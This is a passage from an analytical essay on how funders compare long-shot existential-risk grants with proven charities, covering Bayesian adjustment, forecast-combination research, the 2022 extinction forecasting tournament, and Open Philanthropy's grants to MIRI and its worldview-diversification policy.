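The mean is higher than the median because rare high values dominate it, a point that *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, makes against his adjustment. Here it is the median multiplied by 10^(1.15 × s² ÷ (s² + 1)), which gives these results:

| Error s | B's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean |
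|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100,000 lives | 380,000 lives |
| 1.9 | 80 | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 400 | 4,300 |
| 5.6 | 400,000 | 150 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 115 | 1,600 |

For any error s between about 1.9 and 5.6, the median favours A and the mean favours B. At s = 3, B has a 77% chance of being worth less than A, but half of B's mean comes from a 1.4% chance that it is worth more than 47,000 lives.

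Karnofsky worked with medians in 2014 because the very heavy tails in his example produced means he considered unrealistically high. But if a mean is unrealistic, the distribution is probably wrong too, and switching to the median doesn't correct the distribution. A funder who trusts the distribution and wants to save as many lives as possible in expectation should use the mean. Using the median is more cautious about long shots, and the funder would need a separate reason for that caution.

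A weakness of the mean is that it depends heavily on the prior. As s grows, the adjusted mean falls towards the prior's own mean, about 1,400 lives, which is not far below A. If the prior's standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, its mean is about 2,500 lives, and B beats A however large s is. A's cost per life matters almost as much. At $3,500 per life, the mean favours A once s passes 3.9, but at $5,500 it does so only once s passes 6.6. The median switches to A at about 1.8 and 1.9 respectively.

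For a fair comparison, the funder should adjust A's estimate as well. If that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, A's median falls to about 1,560 lives and its mean to about 1,940. Neither change reverses the choice at s = 3.

The funder also has to find out how the adviser arrived at 10^-8. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* warns that people who supply estimates have often already made some adjustment for their own priors, so adjusting again can count the same pessimism twice. Suppose the adviser first thought of 10^-6, then cut it to 10^-8 because ambitious projects usually fail. With s = 2, adjusting the original figure gives a median of about 4,000 lives, which favours B, while adjusting the reduced figure gives about 1,600, which favours A.

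A bigger problem is deciding which number to adjust. The prior of 100 lives presumably comes from past grants, for which nobody counted the effects on distant generations. The comparable figure for B is its 80 present lives, which is so close to the prior that at s = 3 the adjusted median is 98. If the funder then multiplies by the size of the future, B is worth about 10^8 lives again. Karnofsky prefers to adjust the expected value of the whole action rather than the probabilities inside a model. But a funder who does that with a prior based on present effects is treating the size of the future as a measurement error. A long future is a possibility to weigh by its probability, like the possibility that the painting is an original.

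### Rules that limit B's influence

A funder who ignores probabilities below one in a million gives B no value and chooses A. But a hundred grants like B would together reduce the risk by one in a million, if their effects added up, and so reach the threshold. They would cost $1 billion, roughly what GiveWell expects to grant in 2026 (*Metrics Report 2025*), so a single large funder could pay for them all without breaking the rule.

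Weighing perspectives has no fixed formula, so the funder has to supply the scores. Using the scores from the earlier comparison of vaccines and a pandemic project, the funder chooses A if they give the expected-value calculation less than 25% of the weight.

Bargaining divides the money, so with 30% credence in the far-future worldview and 70% in one that counts only present people, B gets $3 million and A gets $7 million, which is enough for A to save 1,400 lives. B's share rises to about $3.1 million if the delegate for the present-people worldview gives B credit for the present lives it saves. Dividing the money this way assumes that B can do 30% of its work with 30% of the money, which may not be true of a project that needs a laboratory or a minimum number of staff.

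The table gives each rule's choice on the starting figures. The Bayesian rows use s = 3, and the row for weighing perspectives gives the calculation 10% of the weight.

| Rule | Choice | What would change it | Most sensitive input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, all future lives | B, by 50,000 to 1 | A cut in risk below 2 × 10^-13 | Number of future lives |
| Expected value, present lives only | A, by 25 to 1 | A cut above 2.5 × 10^-7 | Cut in risk |
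| Averaging the two models | B, at almost any credence | Credence below about 2 in 100,000 | Credence in the far-future model |
| Expected value when B might do equal harm | B, if it is more likely to help | A chance of helping below 50.001% | Direction of the effect |
| Worst probability function, 45% to 60% chance of helping | A | A lowest chance above 50.001% | The most pessimistic function |
| Bayesian adjustment, median | A, by 2,000 to 400 | An error below 1.9 powers of ten | Error in B's estimate |
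| Bayesian adjustment, mean | B, by 4,300 to 2,000 | An error above 5.6 powers of ten | Spread of the prior |
| Ignoring chances below one in a million | A | Judging 100 such grants together | What counts as one decision |
| Weighing perspectives | A | More than 25% of the weight on the calculation | Limit on the calculation's weight |
| Bargaining | $3 million for B, $7 million for A | Different credences | How the funder divides the worldviews |

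### When B wins on present lives alone

If B cuts the risk by more than 2.5 × 10^-7, it saves more than 2,000 present lives in expectation and beats A without counting future generations. That threshold is 25 times the adviser's guess and assumes that B is certain to help. If B has a 75% chance of lowering the risk and a 25% chance of raising it by the same amount, the required cut doubles to 5 × 10^-7.

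Part of the disagreement disappears at this point, because both expected-value calculations choose B, as does any average of them. The bargain between the two delegates settles on B at a smaller cut. Nash's rule gives B the whole $10 million once the cut reaches 1.75 × 10^-7, at which B saves 1,400 present lives, because the far-future delegate gains a great deal from each extra dollar while the other delegate loses only a little.

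Other rules can still favour A. The cut remains below one in a million, so a funder who ignores chances that small needs a project four times as effective again. A funder who weighs perspectives also stays with A if the scores are unchanged and the calculation still gets only 10% of the weight. Judging the grants by the worst probability function also favours A if B's chance of helping could be as low as 45%. Bayesian adjustment can favour A when the estimate is poor, and under this rule better evidence for the estimate helps B more than a larger estimate does. Even if the cut were 2.5 × 10^-6, enough to save 20,000 present lives, the adjusted median for those lives would exceed A's 2,000 only if the typical error were smaller than a factor of about 7.5.

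Published estimates suggest that a cut of 2.5 × 10^-7 for $10 million might be achievable, but not easily. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* discusses the search for asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. Such impacts happen about once in 100 million years, so if each would kill everyone, the risk is one in a million per century. Astronomers spent roughly $100 million to rule out an imminent impact. At the same rate, $10 million buys a cut of 10^-7, worth 800 present lives, which is ten times better than B but still worse than A. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety spending implies the same rate. According to the essay, later asteroid programmes will probably be less effective because the search has already dealt with much of the danger.

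The same essay cites an estimate from Anna Salamon's talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, that research on AI risk saves eight present lives per dollar. At that rate, $10 million would save 80 million people in expectation, equivalent to cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point. This is 100,000 times the asteroid figure, and the two fall on opposite sides of the point at which B beats A for people alive today.

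## Studies of prediction and expert estimates of extinction

When published estimates differ by a factor of 100,000, a funder can look for the best one or combine several. Karnofsky recommends combining estimates in his GiveWell post on the two procedures, partly because successful forecasters do it. If one component of a good forecasting system disagreed with the rest by a factor of 10^10, he would suspect a coding error before believing it. Psychologists and statisticians have tested parts of his argument for combining estimates for decades, mostly on questions whose answers they could check afterwards.

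### Adding up simple scores

A linear model multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds the results. Researchers usually fit the weights to past cases with known outcomes. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes examined how much the weights matter. He compared predictions from people who had the relevant information, a model that weighted every piece equally, and a model with fitted weights that researchers then tested on new cases. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

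| What people tried to predict | Average judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients had a neurosis or a psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| How teaching staff later rated their graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
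| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Equal weights predicted better than the average judge in every study, and better than fitted weights in three of the four that tried both. Dawes thinks experts know which facts matter and whether each should raise or lower a prediction, but are bad at combining them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical model using the features they had recorded did.

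Fitted weights are unreliable when there are too few cases, because they reflect chance patterns in the data. Dawes says they need at least 15 or 20 cases per variable to beat equal weights. The studies of grades had 90 students and ten variables, or nine cases per variable. The study of neurosis and psychosis had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 cases per variable, which is probably why fitted weights did so much better there.

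Funders of work on extinction have no past cases from which to estimate weights. Dawes recommends equal weights for such situations too, and gives the example of a dispute over which bullets the Denver police should use. Hammond and Adelman asked ballistics experts to score each bullet for stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. They weighted the three scores equally and found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all of them. But that bullet would have beaten the existing one under any weights. Vaccines and a project against pandemics are harder to compare, since each is better in some respect.

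Equal weighting also imposes a cap like Karnofsky's, because Dawes first converts each variable into standard deviations from its average. Among ten projects, none can then score more than three standard deviations above the average, however many lives someone thinks it would save. This does little harm with test scores, which don't vary by factors of a billion.

In the study of ellipses, the experimenters calculated each value by multiplying an ellipse's size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs, yet a model that just added the three had a correlation of 0.97 with the result. Adding is a good substitute for multiplying when the factors vary moderately, but it works badly for the far-future term, whose factors vary over many powers of ten. A funder could add the factors' logarithms instead, but that is equivalent to multiplying the factors, so the funder would be back to using a single model.

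Using Dawes's models also requires knowing whether each variable should raise or lower the prediction. If two variables are uncorrelated, doubling the weight on one gives predictions that correlate 0.80 with those from doubling the weight on the other. Getting the sign wrong distorts the predictions far more, and people disagree about the sign for some projects meant to prevent extinction.

### Averaging forecasts, and when one model wins

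Averaging forecasts works for much the same reasons as equal weighting. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 works and described the results as "virtually unanimous" in showing that combining forecasts improves accuracy, whether they come from people or statistical methods. In one competition that tested many forecasting methods on 1,001 economic series, a simple average of several methods did better than both the individual methods and a more elaborate combination.

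Makridakis and Winkler (1983), in *Averages of Forecasts*, found that as they averaged more methods, accuracy improved and depended less on which methods they picked. Clemen also cites a study in which most of the improvement came from the first two or three forecasts. One would expect this if forecasts share many of their errors.

*Forecast combinations*, a later review by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), found the same pattern. Simple averages often beat weighting schemes that should do better in theory, which forecasters call the "forecast combination puzzle". One explanation is that people have to estimate the weights, and errors in those estimates reduce accuracy by more than better weights would improve it. Early tests found that weights based on estimated correlations did especially badly. So the formula for the effective number of considerations is useful as a warning against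 overconfidence, but a funder shouldn't use guessed correlations to give each adviser a precise weight.

Wang and colleagues also report that averaging helps little when the forecasts rely on the same data and similar methods, and that including poor forecasts can make the average worse. In a later competition with 100,000 time series, a simple average came third on the yearly series, but the three best methods overall all learned from the whole collection at once. The method that came second overall used 42 features of each series to set the weights on nine models. With enough known outcomes to learn from, weighting forecasts unequally can beat a simple average.

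A little algebra shows when a single good model beats the average. Suppose the best of n forecasts has an error variance of 1, the others each have an error variance of k, and all the errors are independent and average zero. The variance of the average's error is

(1 + (n − 1) × k) ÷ n²

This is below 1 only if k is less than n + 1. Averaging two forecasts therefore beats using the better one alone only if the other's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large. With ten forecasts, the other nine can have typical errors up to about 3.3 times as large as the best one's. These limits are lower if the forecasts share errors. Averaging protects people who don't know which model is best, but anyone who does know may lose accuracy by averaging it with worse ones.

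Dawes gives an example of the second kind. Forty-three bank loan officers tried to identify which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios they had requested. They were right 74% of the time on average, while predictions from statistical models that combined several ratios were right about 78% of the time. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right 80% of the time, and only nine of the officers did better than that.

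Some statisticians made a more general objection when researchers first combined forecasts. They said that if adding a second forecast improves on the first, the first model must have left something out, and its author should fix it. That is good advice when somebody can find the fault, but averaging the forecasts is a reasonable substitute when nobody can, as is often the case for an economy or a start-up.

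### Foxes and hedgehogs

Karnofsky relies most directly on Tetlock, whose *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) follows 284 experts who forecast political and economic events over about two decades. Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explained most things through one big idea, from "foxes", who drew on many. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-range questions in their own fields, where they had the most material for constructing a good story. But formal statistical models were more accurate still, so the study is better evidence against confident storytelling than against explicit calculation.

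Karnofsky quotes Silver's account of the same research, in which Tetlock says that foxes do in their own heads what a group of hedgehogs would do together. A fox considers many ideas and then states a probability, which Karnofsky's procedure doesn't require. He says that he is defending better decisions rather than more correct beliefs, and that a funder who weighs perspectives may choose the vaccines without settling how likely the alternative is to work. Someone could also form probabilities like a fox and still maximise expected value.

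Research on crowds has also found that an average forecast can be too cautious. Part of the reason, according to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, is that probabilities can't go below zero or above one. If the right answer is 2%, a guess can be too high by 30 points but too low by only two. The average also doesn't account for evidence that only one forecaster has.

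Extremising corrects for this by pushing the average away from 50%. One simple version squares the odds, so 80% becomes 94%, and 1% becomes about 0.01%. Researchers can use past questions to check whether squaring is too strong. They can't do this for extinction, where squaring odds of 10^-8 makes a project look a hundred million times less valuable.

The choice of average also matters more for tiny probabilities. If two forecasters say 10% and 30%, the ordinary average is 20%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives about 18%. If they say 10^-4 and 10^-8, the ordinary average is 5 × 10^-5 and the geometric mean is 10^-6, fifty times lower. A forecaster could combine election forecasts with either rule for years without learning which one to trust for extinction.

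### Scoring very small probabilities

Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is 40%, someone who says 40% will beat someone who says 30% by an average of 0.01, the square of the difference between the two forecasts. If the true probability is 10^-4, someone who says 10^-4 will beat someone who says 10^-8 by an average of about 10^-8, a million times less, although the second person is wrong by a factor of 10,000.

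A logarithmic score penalises much more heavily the forecaster who gave the lower probability, but only if the event happens. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event with a probability of 10^-4, researchers would need about 30,000 independent questions. For a probability of 10^-8, they would need about 300 million.

People know some tiny probabilities quite well. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put an American's annual risk of dying in a flood at one in eight million. That figure comes from counting deaths in a very large population. Researchers can't estimate the risk of human extinction this way, because there is no population of human species in which to count extinctions.

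Even where researchers can measure accuracy, it is a poor guide to the value of decisions. Suppose there are 100 opportunities to pay $1 for a 1% chance of $1,000, and exactly one pays off. A forecaster who says 0% every time has a Brier score of 0.0100, and one who says 1% has a nearly identical score of 0.0099. But the first would refuse every bet and gain nothing, while the second would take them all and gain $900. Researchers studying accuracy could easily miss this kind of mistake, which worried Wiblin.

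### The 2022 tournament

The most ambitious attempt to estimate extinction risk directly was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in June 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, recruited 169 people to take part. About half were superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions that resolve within a year or two. The rest were experts, some on particular risks such as nuclear war, pandemics or AI. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*), and the institute paid prizes for good forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

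The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so they also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. This may mean that they had better judgement, or only that they understood the other participants better.

The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

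| Risk by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the original hope that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would together produce good predictions. The tournament offered participants money for persuading others, but few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators, so their disagreement about extinction wasn't mainly about what would happen in the next few years.

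The format may have caused some of the stubbornness. Participants who commented on the announcement described teams of about a dozen people with mostly anonymous usernames, hasty notes, and replies that arrived after they had forgotten their own reasoning. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

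The experts weren't a random sample of their fields either. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about extinction is common in that movement. Contact with the movement could have raised the experts' estimates, though people who already think a risk is high also have more reason to join a movement that works on it.

Participants who gave a high estimate for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. Each estimate may therefore partly reflect a general view of how fragile humanity is, so a funder shouldn't treat one person's estimates for AI, pandemics and nuclear war as three independent pieces of evidence.

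For a funder, the gap between 6% and 1% can matter less than uncertainty about what a grant would achieve. If a grant removes a fixed fraction of the total risk, the reduction is six times larger under the experts' 6% than under the 1% figure, whereas the adviser's guess about the invented pandemic project might be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The forecasters estimated the size of the risks, but not how much any grant would reduce them.

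The groups' estimates for particular risks can matter more. The median superforecaster gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and nuclear war 0.074%. Ord's estimates for the following hundred years, which cover existential catastrophe as well as extinction, are about 3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. A project that removed a given fraction of the pandemic risk would achieve about 300 times as much on Ord's figures as on the superforecasters'. Ord and the superforecasters also disagree about which danger is larger.

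### How the question changes the answer

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up survey, it asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X" after showing them examples such as a one-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. Their median answer was one in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to one in 30 million.

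Suppose a $10 million grant would remove a millionth of the total extinction risk. If the first answer is right, the grant cuts the probability of extinction by 5 × 10^-8, which saves 500 million lives in expectation, assuming 10^16 future people. If the second is right, it saves about 670, fewer than the 2,000 that the same money would save through malaria prevention. Even someone who simply maximises expected value would therefore make or reject the grant depending on how the survey question was worded.

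It isn't clear which answer is closer to the truth. A percentage scale encourages people to pick a number between 1 and 99, but a list that includes very unlikely events may lower their answers. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't separate the two effects. One commenter suggested reversing the pairing, with mostly rare events given as percentages and more common ones as odds. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and among experts, who mostly had settled views. Another commenter replied that even a much smaller shift than the public's could be a factor of a thousand.

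The institute also says that people usually ignore rare events, but start to overestimate their probability when asked to think carefully about them (*Input sought on next steps for the XPT*). So asking advisers to study an unlikely disaster may change their estimates even if they learn nothing new about it.

Medians can also hide how varied the answers are. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports an earlier survey in which Americans gave a median estimate of about 15% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. A narrow margin of error around a median means only that the survey has measured the typical opinion precisely, and everyone in the group could still be wrong.

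### Which group was more accurate

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute compared the forecasts with the outcomes and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did much better than educated members of the public.

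These results give Karnofsky's claim mixed support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual forecasters. But the median didn't beat a rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suited simple rules.

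Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. A funder who wanted to follow the best short-term forecasters would therefore have no clear reason to raise or lower their estimate of extinction risk.

Although the two groups scored equally overall, both gave low probabilities to the AI progress that occurred. The institute looked at four measures of progress, including whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across all four measures, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts gave 24.6%. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would have produced about 17%, which is less accurate than the experts' forecasts alone.

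Four related questions don't prove that the experts understand AI well, since the same few advances determined the answers to all of them. Both groups also made mistakes in the other direction, greatly overestimating how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. Experts expected 0.60 million tonnes and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, which was closer to the actual figure of 0.01 million.

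A funder who deferred to the forecasters' consensus in 2022 would probably have expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Averaging the forecasts couldn't have corrected this, because most of the forecasters were wrong in the same direction.

Faster progress weakens one reason for giving the danger little weight, which is that the experts think very capable systems are a long way off. It doesn't show that AI will cause extinction, since someone can expect such systems and still think they will be safe. The next large set of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

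## What funders have done

Foundations have had to decide how much to spend on extinction risks while forecasters still disagreed about them. One case is unusually well documented because Karnofsky published his reasons both for rejecting a small charity that worked on AI risk and for funding it four years later.

### From critic to funder

In May 2012, Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong to explain why GiveWell wasn't recommending the charity. Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute, which studied how to make a superintelligent AI system safe and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Supporters often told Karnofsky that its goal was important enough to justify a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging and referred readers to his 2011 argument for adjusting rough estimates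 towards a prior. He also pointed out that the institute's best-known figures, including Yudkowsky, didn't accept the supporters' argument either and thought the danger from AI was large and likely.

So the two sides mostly disagreed about more ordinary things. Karnofsky's main technical objection was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps displays a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would carry out whatever plan scored best on its programmed goals, so a small mistake in those goals could be disastrous. Karnofsky thought people might well build very capable tools first, and that the institute's plans could increase the danger. He also thought the institute's picture of the future needed too many specific claims to be true at once.

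He also had doubts about the organisation. After more than a decade it had few impressive endorsements or achievements, and its staff seemed to believe, without much evidence, that they were unusually rational.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, accepted many of the criticisms of how it had been run and described what had improved. Yudkowsky answered the point about tools in June 2012. He argued that a tool planning something more complicated than a driving route has to pick a few plans from an enormous number, so it needs some criterion for a good plan. If the criterion is wrong, the tool may display a plan whose dangers no human reader can spot. Its builders would still need the kind of expertise the institute was trying to develop.

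Over the next few years, Karnofsky helped to build Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In September 2016 he published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, one of which was AI risk. He had guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned and weren't bothering to answer the people who worried. The distinction between tools and agents had seemed to be one of those reasons. He changed his view as he got to know the field, saw how people received Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico.

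Earlier in 2016 he had estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He considered 10% a moderately robust lower limit and 1% a highly robust one.

Karnofsky's conclusion changed much more than his procedure. In both 2012 and 2016 he looked separately at the arguments, expert opinion and the institute's record. His reading of expert opinion changed the most. He still didn't accept that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit was enough, but a 10% chance isn't tiny, so he didn't need to.

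He did report one change in how he weighed evidence, which was that he now cared less about feedback loops, meaning frequent and reliable signs of whether a project is working. Research on future AI systems mostly lacks such signs, unlike a vaccination programme. The change matters because a funder who insists on good feedback will reject most work to prevent extinction before estimating its value.

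Supporters of either procedure can cite this story. People who followed the institute's reasoning funded AI safety work years before Karnofsky did, when the field had very little money. But his caution presumably also kept him away from an uncounted number of other causes with equally striking arguments.

Karnofsky's new evidence wasn't entirely independent, either. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that two of its technical advisers on AI, Amodei and Paul Christiano, shared a house with him.

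### The grants to MIRI

Believing that the cause was important didn't settle whether MIRI deserved the money. Open Philanthropy made four main grants:

| Year | Amount | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Possible value of the work, despite strong reservations |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | A very positive review of one result, and a growing AI budget |
| 2019 | More than $2 million over two years | A committee's decision |
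| 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | The same committee's decision |

Before its 2016 grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked its advisers and outside academics to review the group's technical papers. Based on their impressions, it compared the papers to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It made the grant anyway, partly because few people were qualified to judge the research and the reviewers could be wrong. It also hoped the grant would attract more technical people to AI safety and broaden the range of approaches tried.

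In 2017, a respected machine-learning researcher gave a very positive review of MIRI's paper on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy then raised its support for MIRI from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year. A single review can reasonably have that much influence when there are so few others. The case also shows how much a balance of perspectives can depend on whom the funder happens to ask.

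A committee chose the amounts in 2019 and 2020, and Open Philanthropy published much less of the reasoning. About $1.5 million of the 2020 grant came from another donor, Ben Delo. In late 2020, MIRI announced that the research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed. A funder who backs long shots should expect most of them to fail, so this result doesn't show that the grants were mistakes.

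Open Philanthropy also built single models to test its own thinking. In 2021 its researcher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six claims, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

This was his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, and he later raised it to more than 10%. Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and give their own figures. Thorstad gave 0.00002%, while Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, gave more than 77%, nearly four million times as high. The model made it easy to see which of the six claims people disagreed about, which is the use Karnofsky recommends for single-model reasoning, but it did little to bring their estimates closer.

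### Dividing money by credibility

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes the four worldviews it now uses to advise donors and make grants. One prioritises measurable gains in health and wellbeing, often for very poor people, and another prioritises preventing global catastrophes. The third emphasises scientific and technological progress, and the fourth emphasises animal welfare. Coefficient Giving generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, instead of converting everything to one metric. It accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard.

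Coefficient Giving also presents the case against its own policy. Investors diversify because they don't know which share will rise fastest and because a bad bet could ruin them, but a philanthropist can't go bankrupt in the same way. On this argument, a foundation that wants to help others as much as possible should aim for the greatest expected impact, and can take larger risks than an investor.

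Coefficient Giving answers that its uncertainty is more fundamental than an investor's. Investors can wait to see which share did better, but waiting won't show how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a person's. If the worldviews have no common scale, there is no highest expected value to pursue. Coefficient Giving calls this position controversial and doesn't claim that it is obviously right.

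Coefficient Giving adds a practical argument that applies even when the options can be compared on a common scale. The best opportunities in any area run out, so a large funder who spends everything in one area will make weak grants there while missing strong ones elsewhere. For this reason, it thinks smaller donors can sensibly concentrate on one area. It also concedes that the argument is weaker when one worldview looks overwhelmingly better. The invented pandemic project, for instance, saved 50,000 times as many lives as malaria prevention on the far-future calculation. The value of further work on pandemics would have to fall by a factor of 50,000 before diminishing returns alone justified buying malaria medicine.

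So the policy depends mostly on the claim that the worldviews can't be compared. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant observe that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly in proportion to their credence in each worldview, although no earlier philosophical approach to moral uncertainty supports this. Bargaining between worldviews produces that split in the simplest case, but not when the worldviews' interests overlap or returns diminish at different rates.

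Practical considerations also affect the split. In an early plan, Open Philanthropy expected to put about 10% of its available capital into "straightforward charity" (GiveWell's recommendations). It also expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for policy and scientific research, citing a variety of practical reasons. Coefficient Giving says that working in several areas lets it move quickly when its views change, and that lessons from one area can improve its work in another. It doesn't claim to have a precise formula for the split.

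### Expecting most grants to fail

Within a worldview, Coefficient Giving is willing to back projects that will probably fail. Karnofsky called this "hits-based giving" in a 2016 post. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, a philanthropist who paid for much of the research behind the contraceptive pill. A funder who demanded strong evidence or agreement among experts could easily have turned it down.

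In his post, Karnofsky recommends looking for important and neglected problems, understanding the arguments on both sides, and giving a lot of weight to the quality of the people involved. He doesn't ask funders to follow a calculation wherever it leads, though justifying many failures by a few enormous successes can look like a return to single-model reasoning. A funder can take his advice and still weigh perspectives, as long as a low chance of success isn't an automatic reason to refuse.

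Hits-based giving also works best when successes are common enough for the funder to see some. If each grant has an independent 10% chance of a major success, 50 grants have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one. A funder trying to prevent extinction can't expect to see a success. It can only look for intermediate results, such as a new field of research or a change in policy, and guess how much they reduce the risk.

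In 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, which it described as its largest single shift towards global health and wellbeing. It also announced that it was urgently increasing its work on AI and biosecurity, because transformative AI might arrive soon and the world wasn't ready. A funder that followed one far-future calculation, or one that required measured results, would have had little reason to do both.

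In October 2026 it also decided to immediately give the Against Malaria Foundation any shares it receives from charitable investments in AI and biosecurity companies, to avoid keeping a financial interest in those companies.

### Putting every cause on one scale

Rethink Priorities takes nearly the opposite approach to comparison. In May, Rethink Priorities (2026) announced its Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among other funds that work on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. It uses a model that converts all their results into a common unit. The model builds on research from 2023 that partly aimed to test whether maximising expected value puts existential risk above everything else (Davis and Wildeford, *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty*, 2023).

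The researchers first estimated what an extra dollar would achieve in each fund. For each kind of benefit they produced 48 figures, one for each combination of six time periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and eight attitudes to risk, from plain expected value to strong aversion to doing harm. They then defined 14 worldviews, each with its own attitude to risk and its own weights for animals, different human benefits and different time periods. To score a fund under a worldview, they multiplied its effects in each period by that period's weight and added up the results.

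The last period can easily dominate a fund's score. Suppose a fund saves one year of life in the next century and an expected million years of life after year 500. The fund scores 1 under a worldview that gives the last period no weight and 10,001 under one that gives it a weight of 1%. Clara Torres Latorre raised this problem in a comment, and Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities agreed that any weight meaningfully above zero can have a large effect. She said that using several worldviews limits this effect. Five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total credence, ignore everything more than a century away. A very risk-averse worldview might also lead to avoiding some funds that could accidentally increase extinction risk, even if it gives the distant future only a little weight.

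The model distributes an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as the fund receives more money. It repeats this with up to nine methods of combining the worldviews, then averages the allocations, weighting each by how much credence Rethink Priorities gives the method.

An invented example shows how much the methods can differ. Suppose a donor has 40% credence in a worldview that values only animal welfare, 35% in one that values only global health, and 25% in one that values only preventing catastrophes. On a common scale, a dollar is worth a million times as much to the last worldview as to either of the others. If we ignore diminishing returns, the $200 million is divided like this:

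| Method | Animal welfare | Global health | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the most credible worldview | $200 million | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise expected value across worldviews | 0 | 0 | $200 million |
| Nash bargaining | $80 million | $70 million | $50 million |
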